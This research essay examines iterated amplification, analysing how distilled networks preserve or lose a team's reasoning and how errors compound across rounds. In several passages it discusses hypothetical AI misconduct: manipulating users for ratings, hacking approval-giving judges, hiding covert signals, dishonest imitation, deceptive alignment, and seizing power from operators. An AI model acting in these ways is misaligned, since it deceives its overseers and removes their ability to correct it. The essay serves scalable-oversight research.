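# Iterated amplification after the first round: when every node is a distilled network

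## How the loop works and what each node contains

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that no person can perform or judge unaided. Paul Christiano developed the idea in a series of essays, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei implemented it in experiments at OpenAI, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person answers a hard question with the help of many copies of an AI model. A new model learns to produce the team's answers by itself, and copies of it then help the person answer harder questions.

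A machine-learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing, and the method is meant for tasks where that signal is hard to get. In Go, a program can compute the signal from the score, and for labelling images, people can supply it. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems for tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a city's transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these jobs or take in enough of the material to judge someone else's attempt. Waiting for results is possible in principle, but each data point from a transit system takes ten years to arrive. The usual fallback is a proxy, but proxies go wrong under heavy optimisation. For example, a system that maximises reported user satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

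Researchers now call the general problem scalable oversight. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states it as two problems for a function f that people cannot compute: designing a training process that teaches a model f, and checking that the trained model computes f. It argues that the existing literature has neglected the teaching. Iterated amplification is mainly a proposal about teaching, and much of the argument over it concerns whether that training also provides the checking. Scalable oversight has become a practical problem, since Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes frontier models as already contributing to the development of their successors. But the evidence is thin. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. For related methods that have been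 tried, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports mixed results. AI-written critiques, for example, helped individual reviewers but did not make the human-AI team better than the model alone.

### The recursion and its terms

Call the person H, and call the network that comes out of round n A[n], with A[0] as an untrained network. Amplify(H, A[n]) is the team: H splits a question into subquestions, copies of A[n] answer them, and H combines the answers. Each such call, whether H or a network answers it, is a node. Distill trains one network to reproduce the team's answers directly. A round is then

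A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n])).

Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, gives the whole scheme as a loop around this one line, starting from random weights. The random start does no harm, though some readers thought it was a mistake. H ignores the random helpers because they are useless, so the first round amounts to Distill(H). Cotra's worked example starts with a more capable system, a personal assistant A[0] that already imitates H at nearly human level. H gives one copy the client's meeting schedule, another the lunch order and another the household budget, and makes better decisions with their help than H could alone.

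The overseer is whoever supplies the training signal for the next network. In the first round that is H, and afterwards it is the team, which Cotra describes as taking over H's role. One reader took this to mean that something replaces the human, but another answered that H stays the same human throughout and has better helpers each time. The overseer's job also depends on how the new network learns. The overseer provides behaviour to copy if the network learns by imitation, and scores the network's behaviour if it learns from rewards. The 2018 experiments used imitation. Christiano and colleagues expected many applications to use a learned reward instead, and in a comment printed in Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Christiano says the preferred kind of distillation is to maximise the overseer's approval.

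The ideal behind the loop is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. This creates an endless tree of people consulting people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of the amplification step, meaning that another round would not change a network that already answered as HCH does. Training reaches that point only if the network predicts perfectly on every possible input, which would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time.

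A commenter on Cotra's post worked out a finite version in which A[0] is a rock and every team has one human and two helpers. Each round doubles the group that the last network imitated and adds one person, so A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. A[10] would imitate 1,023 people, although only one ever took part.

Christiano wants every round to preserve corrigibility. His essay *Corrigibility* (2017) defines an AI system as corrigible if it helps its operators find out whether they built the right system and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed about its behaviour, helps them clarify what they want, leaves them in effective control of their resources, and helps ensure that their AI systems keep doing all of this. This is much broader than obeying an off-switch, and it differs from sharing the operator's values. A system that optimised somebody's long-term values might temporarily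 take power from that person to expand faster, and Christiano would call it aligned but not corrigible.

Corrigibility matters for the loop because the values of ever larger teams may drift. Christiano argues that a corrigible team would keep working to notice and correct the drift, so each round needs to be only approximately right. He concedes in the same essay that a network that has to learn corrigibility can also fail at it on unusual inputs, so learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against such failures.

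### The 2018 training procedure

Christiano and colleagues write X for the current network and update it continuously, so their training has no sharp boundaries between rounds. Four processes run in parallel:

1. The system samples a question Q and H answers it with X's help. H writes a subquestion Q₁, X returns an answer A₁, and after k such exchanges H writes the final answer A. The system stores the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
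2. A separate network, the human predictor H', trains on these transcripts to predict what H did: which subquestions H asked and which final answer H gave.
3. The system samples more questions, and H' answers them with X's help in the same manner. It records only the pair (Q, A).
4. X trains by supervised learning on those pairs.

So the transcripts go to H' and stop there. X sees questions and final answers, and none of the subquestions in between.

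H' is there to save H's time. Learning how to split questions and combine answers takes far less data than learning to solve the whole task. H answered 7,000 queries during training on the permutation task described below, and between 6,000 and 24,000 on each of the five tasks. Ordinary supervised learning from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. In these experiments, "H" was a hand-written algorithm, and the tasks were small puzzles that split neatly into subquestions. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more queries, since a model of a real person's decisions might have to be a high-quality language model.

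H' has to predict how H reacts to X's answers, so it must keep training as X changes. The helpers in process 3 use a running average of X's weights over roughly the last 1,000 batches instead of the current weights, because early experiments suggested that this made training more stable. The questions that X trains on must include every kind of subquestion that will come up, or X will be a poor helper on the subquestions the team needs it to answer.

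### One question over three rounds

A permutation σ reshuffles a set, sending each element to another (or to itself) with no two landing in the same place. Write σᵏ(x) for the element reached by starting at x and applying σ k times. The 2018 task used sets of up to 64 elements and values of k up to 63. H knows two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

H can also look up a single application, σ(x), which Christiano and colleagues call a primitive question. The task itself supplies the correct answer immediately, without using a network.

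In this example, σ acts on a set of twelve elements, running 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 9 → 5 → 12 → 3 → 10 → 6 → 11 → 8 and back to 1. For simplicity, we assume that training falls into separate rounds and that each one succeeds.

| Round | Question | Subquestions and answers | Who answers them | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ²(1) | σ(1) = 4, σ(4) = 7 | Lookup in the task | 7 |
| 2 | σ⁴(1) | σ²(1) = 7, σ²(7) = 9 | A[1] | 9 |
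| 3 | σ⁸(1) | σ⁴(1) = 9, σ⁴(9) = 10 | A[2] | 10 |

H, or the fixed rule that stands in for H, splits the question and combines the answers in each row. In the first round, a person can read the entire computation, and each line is a fact that anyone can look up. A[1] trains on many such answers, and also on cubes, which need only one more lookup.

The second-round transcript looks just as tidy, but 7 and 9 are now outputs of A[1], and the transcript omits 4 and 2, the elements σ passes through to reach them. A[1] may not compute those elements at all. The third-round transcript is still two lines long and omits six of the eight elements on the path. Each round doubles the range of exponents the answers cover, while the transcript stays the same length. Five rounds cover every exponent up to 63, and a fifth-round transcript for σ³²(1) would again contain two subquestions.

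In the rows from σ⁴ upwards, the rule for even exponents requires no lookups. H sees only the questions and answers it handles, while X reads the whole permutation. In the third round, H therefore combines two numbers without looking at σ itself. A patient reader could still catch a mistake in this toy task by tracing eight arrows by hand, but nobody can check a transit plan that way.

The 2018 procedure replaces H with H' for every pair that X trains on. The subquestions in the table and the final answer then also come from a network, so the second and third rows contain nothing that a person or a fixed rule produced on the spot.

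### What fills the tree

Iterated amplification gives weaker grounds for confidence in alignment than *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) claims. The paper concludes that the method ensures alignment because everything the stronger AI can do "originates from human supervision". This conclusion relies on picturing the method as something like a huge pyramid of human-like assistants, with a person at the top who answers for the whole.

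The full tree of calls never runs. Answering σ³²(1) by H's rules all the way down would take 31 splits and 32 lookups, but the fifth-round team performs one split, makes two calls to A[4], and stops. A[4] does not call A[3]. In the continuous version of training, A[3] no longer exists, because later updates have overwritten it. Christiano and colleagues state explicitly that each iteration performs a single step of decomposition and that the trained network may solve the task in a completely different way from H. Training builds the work of the tree's deeper levels into the network's weights. In systems of the kind described in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), by contrast, the model splits up a task while answering it and hands the parts to further model calls, so these calls actually run and leave a record.

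The person at the top is also partly a formality, because the definition keeps H there but H' does the routine work. Hubinger notes that the model can take H's place a fixed fraction of the time, or whenever it is confident, and treats the result as effectively the same procedure. Christiano and colleagues anticipated that a sophisticated X might take over even finding useful subquestions. When Nguyen suggested that an AI might have to run the amplification and distillation steps, Christiano replied that both are just programs that call X and can run indefinitely.

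After that, the human's contribution is a sample of decisions from which H' generalises. Byrnes, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), discusses a related design in which a supervisor approves or rejects an AI's plans. Useful work would need billions or trillions of these evaluations, far too many for people, so a learned substitute has to make them. Byrnes asks what happens when the substitute's evaluations diverge from the ground truth, and the same question applies to H', which is also a learned substitute.

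"Originates from human supervision" is therefore a fair description in the sense that the process starts with H's decisions. But that guarantees little about the result several networks later. Cotra is more careful on this point and lists the preservation of alignment by both Distill and Amplify among the conditions for the scheme to work.

### Where the goal comes from

The closest working relatives of the scheme are DeepMind's game-playing programs, AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019) presents the Go program as a proof of concept. In AlphaZero, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, one network reads a board position and outputs move probabilities p together with v, an estimate of how the game will end. A tree search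 calls this network many times and arrives at better move probabilities, π. That is the amplification. The network then trains to produce π directly, which is the distillation. Training minimises

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The term π·log p trains the network to match the search's moves, much as X learns to imitate its team. The term c‖θ‖² only keeps the weights θ small. The term (z − v)² has no counterpart in iterated amplification, because z is the result of the finished game, which the rules score as −1, 0 or +1 regardless of the network's prediction.

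The search alone would not provide this anchor. In *fig's shortform*, the LessWrong user fig corrects Christiano's description, noting that AlphaGo Zero's search stops at a position and uses the network's estimate of it instead of playing the game out to the end. Bad estimates will therefore misdirect the search. The results of finished games correct these estimates.

Iterated amplification has no external objective, such as the result of a finished game, to train against. Christiano and colleagues call this the key difference between their method and the family of methods that includes AlphaGo Zero's. The goal exists only in how H breaks up questions and combines answers. When H weighs a transit plan's cost against its benefits, no outside score shows whether H weighed them well, and X has to learn those value judgments along with everything else. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated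 amplification* (2018) says that AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch.

In a comment on Christiano's 2019 post, Charlie Steiner observed that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps the network from departing from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and gave this as part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments, in which X did learn all five tasks. Another commenter objected that amplification is also grounded at the bottom of the tree, where H has no helper to consult. This is partly right. In the permutation task, lookups keep supplying correct squares and cubes throughout training, but they correct only the answers to easy questions. A team working on σ⁸ gets whatever A[2] returns, whereas AlphaZero gets a true result from every game it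 finishes, however strong it is.

The rules of the task will therefore not expose an error in A[2]'s output. The only overseer capable enough to notice one is a team that itself consists of learned networks. Can such a team still oversee the network it is training? If it misses a defect, does the next round remove the defect or pass it on to the successor?

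## What distillation keeps and what it discards

How much a new network retains from the team it imitates depends on the training target, the material it learns to reproduce. In the 2018 experiments, the target was only the team's final answer A to each question Q, and training raised p(A | Q), the probability that the network gives that answer.

The most obvious loss in distillation is the subquestions. H's reasons are lost earlier, when the transcript is made. It records which subquestions H asked, but not why H chose them or how H weighed the replies, so H' can only infer the reasons from the choices.

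H also knows things that don't appear in the question. Suppose H rejects a transit plan with a tunnel because H remembers a flood in that part of the city. The record contains the plan and the rejection but not the reason. If the plan was also expensive, the network may learn to reject expensive plans and then approve a cheap tunnel in the same area. More examples help if cost and flood risk vary separately, but some of what H remembers won't be reflected in any question. Every system that learns from recorded human decisions has this problem. A human apprentice can avoid much of it by asking H for reasons, which a network training on fixed pairs can't do.

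Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training" and that the network may learn heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. Their network's design encourages such heuristics. Six layers process the entire context, such as the full permutation, before any question arrives. Three more layers then use the result to answer a whole batch of questions, and this reuse made training about ten times faster. H, by contrast, starts from a question and looks up single facts.

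A nine-layer network can't follow the 32 arrows of σ³² at one arrow per layer. It might instead work out in advance where every element lands after two, four and eight steps and then look up what it needs, or it might do something else. The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show which method the network uses.

The scheme needs this freedom because each doubling of the exponent roughly doubles H's full tree of calls, while the distilled network answers in one pass. Running H's rules directly as a recursive program was inefficient on all five tasks. Christiano and colleagues expect the same of interesting problems in general. They think people can often divide such problems into easier parts, but solving the parts independently can take far more work than considering the whole.

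Nobody can read or edit the procedure a distilled network has learned. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) reports that in current systems, moving a procedure into a model's weights removes the need to retrieve it each time but makes an exact instruction harder to inspect or update. If H decides that past teams gave too little weight to disruption during construction, H can change a written rule in a minute, but would have to retrain a network that learned the old weighting from thousands of answers. The survey also covers AgentDistill, a method that packages a teacher's abilities as tools a smaller model can call, without changing the smaller model's weights. This keeps the procedure outside the network, but the tools then have to run every time, which is the computation distillation is meant to avoid.

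### What students take from their teachers

Whether a student network copies its teacher's procedure or finds another is partly an empirical question, and several groups have worked on it since 2025. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to distilling an amplified team. The team was usually five copies of one language model, which debated by answering the same question, reading each other's reasoning and revising their own. The researchers then trained a single model on the results. The main teacher had 32 billion parameters and the students between 0.6 and 8 billion. Over 120 experiments, the students improved by 4.8% on average and came close to the full debate's performance.

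A side experiment by Luo and colleagues is more relevant to the 2018 procedure because it trained models on answers without any reasoning. After training on the correct answers to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, four of the five models got worse at the same kind of problem. Llama3-8B fell from 75.3% to 63.6% and Qwen3-8B from 88.2% to 81.4%, while Gemma-7B rose from 51.1% to 56.6%. When Llama3-8B trained on reasoning from the debates instead, it scored between 75.8% and 77.8%. On medical multiple-choice questions, which depend more on knowing facts, answer-only training helped all five models.

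Luo and colleagues conclude that answers alone encourage shallow shortcuts. There may also be a simpler cause, since a model trained on bare answers probably stops writing out the steps it needs for the arithmetic. The 2018 networks did learn to solve their puzzles from answers alone, but a program could generate as many of those puzzles as training required. For iterated amplification to work with language models, it would probably have to distil some of the team's written reasoning as well as its answers.

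That would restore part of the decomposition, at least as text. In *AgentArk*, a separate language model graded the students' written solutions, and the average score for checking intermediate steps rose from 2.41 to between 3.48 and 4.07, depending on the training method. But the grades covered only what the students wrote, which may not be how they reached their answers. Luo and colleagues could also discard any reasoning that led to a wrong answer because they had an answer key, which a team working beyond human scale would not have.

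Even a student that sees every step may combine the steps differently. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as a coding agent, with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student model trained on records of Claude's work. It covers 284 runs by the teacher and 498 by the student on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. The student used the teacher's full range of actions, but its successful runs shared only 20.4% of the teacher's "tool signatures", the paper's measure of patterns in tool use, and its failed runs shared 19.3%. The paper suggests that mimicking the teacher's procedure may help the student succeed, but a difference of about one percentage point is weak evidence for that. Two runs by the teacher would also differ from each other, so the low overlap may exaggerate how much the student's procedure differs from the teacher's.

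*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) examines the inside of the networks, using a task in which a model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. Llama models do this with attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, and earlier research had identified which heads they use. Wadhwa and colleagues matched heads in a one-billion-parameter student to heads in an eight-billion-parameter teacher. They trained some students only on the teacher's outputs, and others with an added term that rewards activity in the matched heads for being similar to the teacher's.

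| Measure | Before training | Outputs only | Outputs and matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of matched heads (0 to 1) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention on the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of the heads' causal importance | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

Training on outputs raised the student's accuracy from 0.68 to 0.73 when it adjusted only the relevant heads, and to 0.75 when it adjusted the whole network. The student improved, but its mechanism moved only slightly towards the teacher's. The added term worked better on every measure and brought accuracy to 0.77, but it requires a single teacher whose mechanism researchers already understand. An amplified team doesn't meet this requirement, because part of its procedure is in H's head and part is in the exchange of messages.

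*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) found that student models reorganise what they inherit from the teacher. The paper compared GPT-2 with its distilled version, DistilGPT2, on continuing a sequence of numbers. The student had merged the work of two of the teacher's processing blocks into one, had lost an attention head that detects repeated items, and depended more on the parts that remained. Disabling the head that detects numbers cut the teacher's preference for the right answer by 33% and the student's by 88%.

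Similar performance didn't guarantee similar computation. BERT and DistilBERT performed more similarly than the two GPT-2 models did, but their internal computations were less alike. A larger pair, with eight and four billion parameters, was more alike internally than either of these pairs, so distillation may reorganise the computation less when the student has spare capacity. All the students in these studies were smaller than their teachers. A[n+1] can be as large as A[n], but it still has to fit the work of many copies of A[n] into one network.

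Distillation can discard parts of the teacher that were unhelpful. For example, GPT-2 had a block that pushed it towards repeating the last number in a sequence instead of continuing the sequence, and DistilGPT2 had no equivalent. A student can also pick up its teacher's traits when nobody intended it to, even from data that seem unrelated to those traits.

### Copying the team or earning its approval

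A student can be trained to imitate an overseer or to earn its approval, and the choice determines which faults are likely. Imitation goes wrong when the student can't do what the team does. If the team answers a question with a long, careful argument and the student can't sustain one, the student's closest match may copy the opening, the tone and the confident conclusion, with no sound reasoning in between. A short answer that admitted uncertainty would be more useful but less like the team's.

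This problem should get worse with each round, as the team's abilities increasingly exceed what one network can reproduce. Luo and colleagues saw something similar when they enlarged the debate from five copies to ten and twenty. Their eight-billion-parameter student kept improving a little, but their 0.6-billion-parameter student gained nothing and sometimes got worse.

If the student trains for the team's approval instead, it can look for the best answer within its own abilities. But training favours any answer that earns a high score, including one that exploits the judge's weaknesses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagines training a very capable system to win approval from people of below-average intelligence who each work for a single day,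 and expects it to hack them, since people "are not secure systems". Christiano's design tries to avoid that mismatch by using a whole team as the judge, which should be smarter than the network it scores.

Imitation and approval training would have different results even if both worked perfectly. Perfect imitation leads to HCH, a tree of people consulting people, and we can at least reason about how people behave. With perfect approval training, each person in the tree reads answers that training has selected for their effect on the reader.

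Luo and colleagues tried both kinds of training on their debates. For the approval version, they trained a model to score each step of reasoning, then trained the student to maximise the score minus a penalty, β·D(π‖π₀), for moving away from a reference version of itself. D measures how far the outputs of the current student, π, differ from those of the reference student, π₀, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Such a penalty limits how far a student can exploit weaknesses in the scorer, but it also limits how much the student can learn.

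Neither method was consistently better. Qwen3-8B started at 88.2% on GSM8K, fell to about 87% when it was trained to imitate the debates' reasoning, and reached 89.1% when it was trained on the scores. Gemma-7B started at 51.1% and, with a weaker teacher, reached about 65% by imitation but only 52.7% by training on the scores. Training on scores gave steadier but often smaller gains. The scoring model was also trained on labels of correct and incorrect steps, which again requires an answer key.

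### X and only X

Yudkowsky's more general objection is that it is easy to check that an output has a desired property X, but hard to check that the process behind it optimised for X and nothing else. He calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem (the 2018 paper uses X differently, for the network). His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, which can be tested by running it on scrambled cubes and counting the moves. The program might also vary the activity of the computer's memory so that the hardware emits mobile-phone signals, and a test of cube-solving would never reveal that.

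A developer who can write a test for X and doesn't care about hidden extras can start training at once. A careful developer also needs a training signal for the absence of those extras, and Yudkowsky knows of no simple one. He thinks it plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to a careful project.

In replies printed within Yudkowsky's post, Christiano accepts the problem but describes its source differently. In his account, training optimises the network only for X, but this can produce a network that itself pursues some other goal Y, and its outputs then serve both X and Y.

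Imitation seems to avoid this problem, and Yudkowsky calls this the most interesting idea in Christiano's proposal. An exact copy of H has H's properties and no others, so if H has no wish to send secret signals, neither does the copy. Nobody has to define the forbidden extra properties or test for them.

An approximate copy doesn't have this guarantee, and how much protection remains depends on the kind of error. If the copy behaves just like Christiano with an IQ five points lower, Yudkowsky would still trust it not to hide signals in a program. If the copy's outputs are merely close to the original's by some numerical measure, he expects the protection to disappear quickly, since a clever system can do a lot of harm with small changes. And if the copy only has to be good enough that people can't tell it from a person, it may contain anything that people can't detect.

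Small deviations are also hard to catch by comparing a copy with the original. Yudkowsky gives a calculation, which in simplified form runs as follows. A dishonest imitator predicts H's messages exactly as an honest one does, except that it moves one millionth of its probability to harmful messages that H would never send. Every message that H really sends is then 1 − 10⁻⁶ times as likely under the dishonest imitator. After N messages, the odds that the imitator is dishonest have shrunk by a factor of

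(1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ ≈ e^(−N/1,000,000).

A million messages reduce the odds only to about 37% of their starting value, and reducing them a thousandfold takes about seven million. In Yudkowsky's version, each sample requires a day of a person's thought, so the test would take about 19,000 years of human labour. Christiano's best guess is that better mathematics could reduce the requirement to a fixed number of samples for each bad imitator, though he offers no method in his reply. A difference of one part in a million in average training loss would be too small to notice.

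Exact imitation is also very hard. Yudkowsky points out that it is harder to build a Go program whose play scholars can't distinguish from that of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, than one that beats him. A person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A system that imitated a person perfectly would probably have to be more capable than that person, and so dangerous itself. If we could already trust such a system to do the imitating, we would have solved much of the problem that imitation was meant to solve.

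### Imperfect copies of imperfect teams

Iterated amplification therefore has to work with imperfect copies, and from the second round on, it copies teams that already include such copies. Yudkowsky writes D for the degree of imperfection a scheme allows. A D-imitation is a copy of a person with errors of that size, and a DD-imitation is a similarly imperfect copy of a team of D-imitations. Because A[0] is useless, A[1] is a D-imitation of H, and A[2] and later versions are DD-imitations.

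Yudkowsky lists what he would have to believe before taking a practical interest in the scheme. AI systems would have to be able to learn both kinds of imitation before unaligned ones caused a catastrophe. Both kinds would have to preserve the original people's goodness robustly, despite the errors. Teams of D-imitations would have to be capable enough for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to make the world safe from other dangerous AI, and the members' good intentions would have to govern what the team did as a whole. An imperfect copy of the team would have to preserve that too.

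Finally, developers would need a way to get faithful imitation from powerful systems that might not be trustworthy. If they can trust a single system to imitate faithfully, Yudkowsky asks why they don't align a powerful AI the same way. Otherwise, they need a method of combining many untrusted systems. That method could use perhaps a hundred carefully chosen people, and could slow the work about twentyfold but not a millionfold.

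Of the conditions, the distillation experiments have some bearing only on the one about goodness, and they don't support it. In these experiments, students matched their teachers' outputs on the tested inputs but computed them differently. Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on the computation, and working inside an enormous team of copies is an unfamiliar situation for an imitation of one person. However, the experiments dealt with boxes and number sequences, so they don't show how well honesty or good intentions would survive distillation.

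The condition is also harder to meet for DD-imitations than for D-imitations, whatever the size of the errors. The argument that a copy has only the original's properties is reassuring when the original is a person we trust, but the original of A[2] is a team that includes A[1]. Even a perfect copy of that team would reproduce any hidden fault of A[1] that affects the team's answers.

The same gap limits how far a recent defence of imitation applies here. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) explain why they reject six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. One is deceptive alignment, the worry that a network might behave well in training while pursuing another goal. If they are right, the case for A[1] is much stronger than Yudkowsky allows, but A[2] imitates humans only through A[1].

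Christiano replies that he never counted on perfect imitation. He agrees that it would solve the X-and-only-X problem but doesn't find it plausible. He wants to accept imitations that "mess up all over the place" as long as their mistakes all come from ordinary incompetence and not from pursuing a harmful end. He hopes to ensure this by having a more capable overseer examine the weaker network's reasoning, which he calls informed oversight, and by using separate techniques to find the situations in which a network would behave worst. He writes that if somebody convinced him either was impossible, he would largely accept that he was "doomed". Even if incompetence explains every mistake, a team that makes many of them still has to produce answers good enough to train its successor.

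## How errors grow, shrink or settle from round to round

A network's mistakes can ruin the loop even if they are all accidents that affect one call and not the next. This is because every answer in A[n+1]'s training data is built from several answers by A[n], which learned from answers that were each built from several by A[n−1]. Whether errors accumulate depends mainly on how many sub-answers each answer needs and how many of the team's errors the next network copies.

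### The arithmetic of random errors

Let ε[n] be the chance that A[n] gets a question wrong, for the hardest kind of question it has trained on. To answer the next harder kind, a team needs k sub-answers from A[n], and all k have to be right. Assume that H makes no mistakes and that errors strike separate calls independently. The team is then right with probability (1 − ε[n])ᵏ, so while ε[n] is small, the team is wrong with probability of about kε[n]. The new network also copies the team imperfectly, which adds an error δ. Together,

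ε[n+1] ≈ kε[n] + δ.

If k = 5 and ε[1] = δ = 0.0001, or one error in ten thousand answers, the second network's error is 5 × 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0006. The third network's is 0.0031, the fourth's 0.0156, the fifth's 0.0781 and the sixth's 0.39. By that point the approximation is too high, because it counts an answer with two errors twice. Multiplying the chances of success instead gives an error of 0.32 for the sixth network and 0.86 for the seventh.

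Written out in full, the approximation for round six is

ε[6] ≈ δ(1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125) = 3,906δ,

and 3,906 is the number of nodes in a six-level tree in which every question above the bottom level has five subquestions. The error is what it would be if that whole tree ran and each node had one chance in ten thousand of going wrong.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives the same limit for a single step. If n workers handle separate subtasks and nobody checks their results, the combined answer fails at most n times as often as one worker. Correlated errors can only lower this figure. If all five helpers always failed together, the team would fail no more often than one of them. However, averaging can't remove errors that every copy shares.

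The error grows with the depth of the decomposition, not the length of training. In the permutation task, an answer for σ³² always rests on five levels of questions. Each answer needs only two sub-answers from the network, so the formula gives an error of 31δ at the fifth level. More training would not change the 31, though it might well reduce δ. A transit plan has no fixed depth, and each further round can make it rest on another level of sub-answers, which can increase the error.

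Error grows much more slowly when distillation is repeated without amplification. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) measures the error of a distilled model as the fraction of inputs on which it disagrees with its source. Suppose model g disagrees with model f on a fraction e₁ of inputs, and h, distilled from g, disagrees with g on a fraction e₂. Then h can disagree with f only on inputs where g disagrees with f or h disagrees with g, so on at most e₁ + e₂ of the inputs. Boix-Adserà uses this to prove that distillations compose. Six distillations in a row with an error of 0.0001 each give a total error of at most 0.0006, which the amplified loop reaches in its second round. The bound has no factor of k because each answer of the new model copies one answer of the old one.

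The lemma assumes that the new kind of model can match the old one as closely as we like. Boix-Adserà notes that the lemma fails for "agnostic" distillation, where the student only has to do about as well as the best model of its kind. The disagreements still add up, but each can be large, and the last student may be much worse than one that learned directly from the first model. Distilling large teams into small students is probably an agnostic case.

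Boix-Adserà also proves that where perfect distillation is possible, the number of training examples needed to bring the error below e grows only in proportion to 1/e. This gives a rough estimate of how many a deep tree would need. To keep the sixth-round error at 1% with k = 5, δ would have to be about 0.0000026, which is 39 times smaller than in the example above and would take about 39 times as much training data. But the theorem assumes that the distillation procedure can inspect the source model's full description, and a team that includes a person has no such description.

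### When distillation removes part of the noise

We have assumed so far that the new network copies all of the team's errors, which is too pessimistic if the errors are random. Suppose that 2% of the squares in the permutation data are wrong at random. A network with limited capacity that sees millions of examples can fit 98% of them by learning to square a permutation. No simple rule predicts the other 2%, so the network will tend to learn the squaring rule and not the errors.

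Let c be the fraction of the team's errors that survive distillation. The recursion becomes

ε[n+1] ≈ ckε[n] + δ.

If ck is below 1, the error settles at δ/(1 − ck), which is found by setting ε[n+1] equal to ε[n]. With k = 5 and c = 0.1, ck is 0.5 and the error settles at 0.0002, twice the error of a single distillation.

| Round | All errors survive (k = 5, c = 1) | A tenth survive (k = 5, c = 0.1) | Distillation only, at most |
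|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.010% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.015% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0.31% | 0.018% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.019% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 0.019% | 0.05% |
| 6 | 32% | 0.020% | 0.06% |

At c = 0.2, ck is 1, and the error grows by δ in each round, as in a chain of plain distillations. At higher values of c, it grows exponentially again. With k = 5, a student that makes half as many mistakes as its team still has about two and a half times the error of the helpers the team used. For the error to settle, the student has to answer the harder questions about as reliably as the previous network answered the easier ones.

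### The 2018 experiments and a small follow-up

The experiments by Christiano and colleagues are the most direct test of whether the loop is stable. In each of the five tasks, the network read a large body of facts and answered questions about it.

| Task | Typical question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | 6,000 |
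| Permutation powering | Where is x after k applications of σ? | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all inputs that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many one-way links lead from x to y? | 24,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network on correct answers. The network trained by amplification reached nearly the same accuracy on all five tasks and trained at worst modestly slower. It needed about twice as much computation per question, because producing each training answer took three to ten calls to the network and to H'.

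Christiano and colleagues also plotted accuracy on permutations separately by depth. On squares and cubes, the team soon made almost no errors, since these need only lookups. At every depth, the network was less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team at depth d + 1 was slightly less accurate than the network at depth d. They explain that the team needs several correct answers from the network to produce one of its own.

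The errors therefore increased with depth, but δ kept shrinking as training continued, and a depth of five multiplies it by only about 31. Continuous training also helped correct earlier mistakes. When the network's answers for σ⁴ improve, the team's answers for σ⁸ improve too, and the network trains on the better ones. The procedure relied on this correction to some extent, because it moved on to larger puzzles as soon as the network matched 85% of its training answers, and accuracy dropped each time before recovering.

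Some of the decompositions also contain checks. To find the first step on the shortest path from x to y, H asks the network for a candidate, then gets a second one by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x. H looks up whether each candidate is next to x and, if both are, asks the network which is closer to y. If sub-answers contradict each other, H can return a question mark instead of an answer. With these checks, a single wrong sub-answer often does no harm, so k overstates how fast errors grow.

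These results come from favourable conditions. The hand-written H never made a mistake, lookups were always right, and every question had one correct answer. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. The experiments do show that the lack of an outside score doesn't by itself make the loop unstable.

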